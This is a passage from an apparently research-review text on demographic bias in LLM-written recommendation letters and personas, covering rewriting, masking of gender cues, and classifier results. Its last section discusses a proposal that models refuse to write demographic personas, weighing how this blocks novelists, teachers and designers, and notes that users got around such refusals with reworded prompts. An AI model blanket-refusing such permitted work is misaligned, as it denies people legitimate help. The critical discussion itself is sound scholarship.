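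In their main text, Le Jeune and colleagues describe the second instruction as encouraging diverse and inclusive characters, but the wording in their appendix doesn't mention diversity. The test therefore can't show whether asking for diverse characters would help. In Cao and colleagues' persona study, where the prompt already asked for diverse profiles, telling the model to avoid stereotypes did not significantly improve any score.

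### Rewriting letters

Another approach is to correct a text after the model has written it. Wan and Chang propose selective rewriting, in which a classifier finds the communal sentences in a letter and a language model rewrites only those sentences to make them more agentic. They report that this reduced bias more reliably than instructions in the prompt.

Rewriting communal sentences as agentic ones can narrow the gap between groups even when every group's letters are treated the same way. In ChatGPT's letters, 59.9% of the sentences about White men and 52.3% of those about Black women were agentic. If half of the communal sentences in every letter were made agentic, these figures would rise to about 80% and 76%, narrowing the gap from 7.6 points to 3.8. The share of communal sentences would still be 19% higher in Black women's letters than in White men's. And if the same classifier selects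 the sentences and scores the result, the score will improve even if human readers notice little difference.

Rewriting a letter to remove stereotypes can also exaggerate what an applicant did. For example, "supported her team" can become "led her team", which may be false. Removing communal language may also be the wrong goal. In *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?*, Leung, Sagar and colleagues (2023) argue that referees shouldn't cut back on calling women caring, since every doctor should be caring, but should describe all candidates in comparable ways.

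One editorial suggests giving a model the applicant's CV or having it polish the referee's own draft, with the referee responsible for the final letter. This suggestion is untested, but it is consistent with the evidence that letters for men and women differ less when the prompt contains real information about the applicant.

### Removing gender cues

A stricter goal is to make it impossible to tell the applicant's gender from a letter. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, tried this with 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology residency programme (6,205 for men and 2,787 for women).

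Researchers replaced names with placeholders and changed every explicitly male word to its female counterpart, so "he" became "she" and "fraternity" became "sorority". They then trained three language models to predict the applicant's gender from the resulting text.

Next, they used two methods to find the words that most revealed gender. SHAP estimates how much each word contributed to a classifier's prediction. TF-IDF gives high scores to words that are frequent in one set of texts but rare in others. For each method, they masked the top ten nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender and retrained the classifiers.

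The table gives two figures for each test. Accuracy is the share of all letters that the classifier got right. Balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates on letters for men and letters for women, so guessing gives 50% regardless of how many letters are for men.

| Letters | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues removed | 63.3% (balanced 57.3%) | 61.0% (55.0%) | 61.2% (56.3%) |
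| SHAP words also masked | 59.7% (56.0%) | 58.5% (57.0%) | 69.0% (50.0%) |
| TF-IDF words also masked | 61.0% (57.0%) | 55.5% (54.0%) | 68.5% (49.7%) |

After explicit cues were removed, the letters still carried some information about gender, but the signal was weak. Balanced accuracy was 57.3%, which is too far above 50% to be chance with about 900 test letters. With explicit cues left in, DistilBERT was right 99.9% of the time. The abstract reports accuracy of up to 68% after the cues were removed and calls this significant leakage of gender. Balanced accuracy is the better measure because 69% of the letters are for men, so a program that always guessed "male" would be right 69% of the time.

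Masking further words changed the balanced accuracy of DistilBERT and RoBERTa by at most two points, and in one case raised it. Llama 2's balanced accuracy fell to 50%, but a classifier that called nearly every letter male would get the same scores, so the drop doesn't show that masking worked.

Not all revealing words are signs of bias. "Delightful" and "wonderful" pointed to women, which may reflect a difference in how referees praise people. "Military" and "combat" pointed to men, probably because more of the male applicants had served. Deleting those military terms would hide real experience. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and add that masked letters can be ungrammatical, which makes them more suitable for software than for human readers.

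A letter can reveal gender without being unfair, so a classifier's success in detecting gender isn't enough to show that a letter-writing model is biased, unless the prompts give men and women the same record. Leininger and colleagues' German résumés met that condition, and their classifiers did much better.

### Refusing to write personas

Cheng and colleagues suggest that models could decline to write personas of demographic groups, on the grounds that nobody can do so without relying on stereotypes. They call this critical refusal, a term borrowed from others, and recommend that researchers study it further.

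Users can easily get around a refusal, as Cheng and colleagues did with ChatGPT by using prompts that forbid it to name the group. Refusal also can't help when the user names no group and the model supplies the stereotype itself, for example by making a banker Jewish.

No one seems to have measured how much refusals would harm legitimate users. A novelist may want a first sketch of a Latina character, a teacher may need example texts, and a software designer may want imaginary users who aren't all White men. A model could also refuse to help a Black woman describe herself if it reacts only to the words "Black woman". *Redirected, Not Removed* cites a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues that found models refusing harmless requests, and warns that safety training can lead models to treat different kinds of content unequally.

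Unequal refusals would themselves be a form of marking. If a model describes White men on request but declines to describe Asian women, it still treats White men as ordinary people and Asian women as a special case. Refusing every such request would avoid this but also block the harmless ones. A model could instead ask what the character does, wants or worries about, which would at least give it something besides race and gender to write about. However, in Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' study, "resilience" remained among the top words for Black personas even with a full profile.
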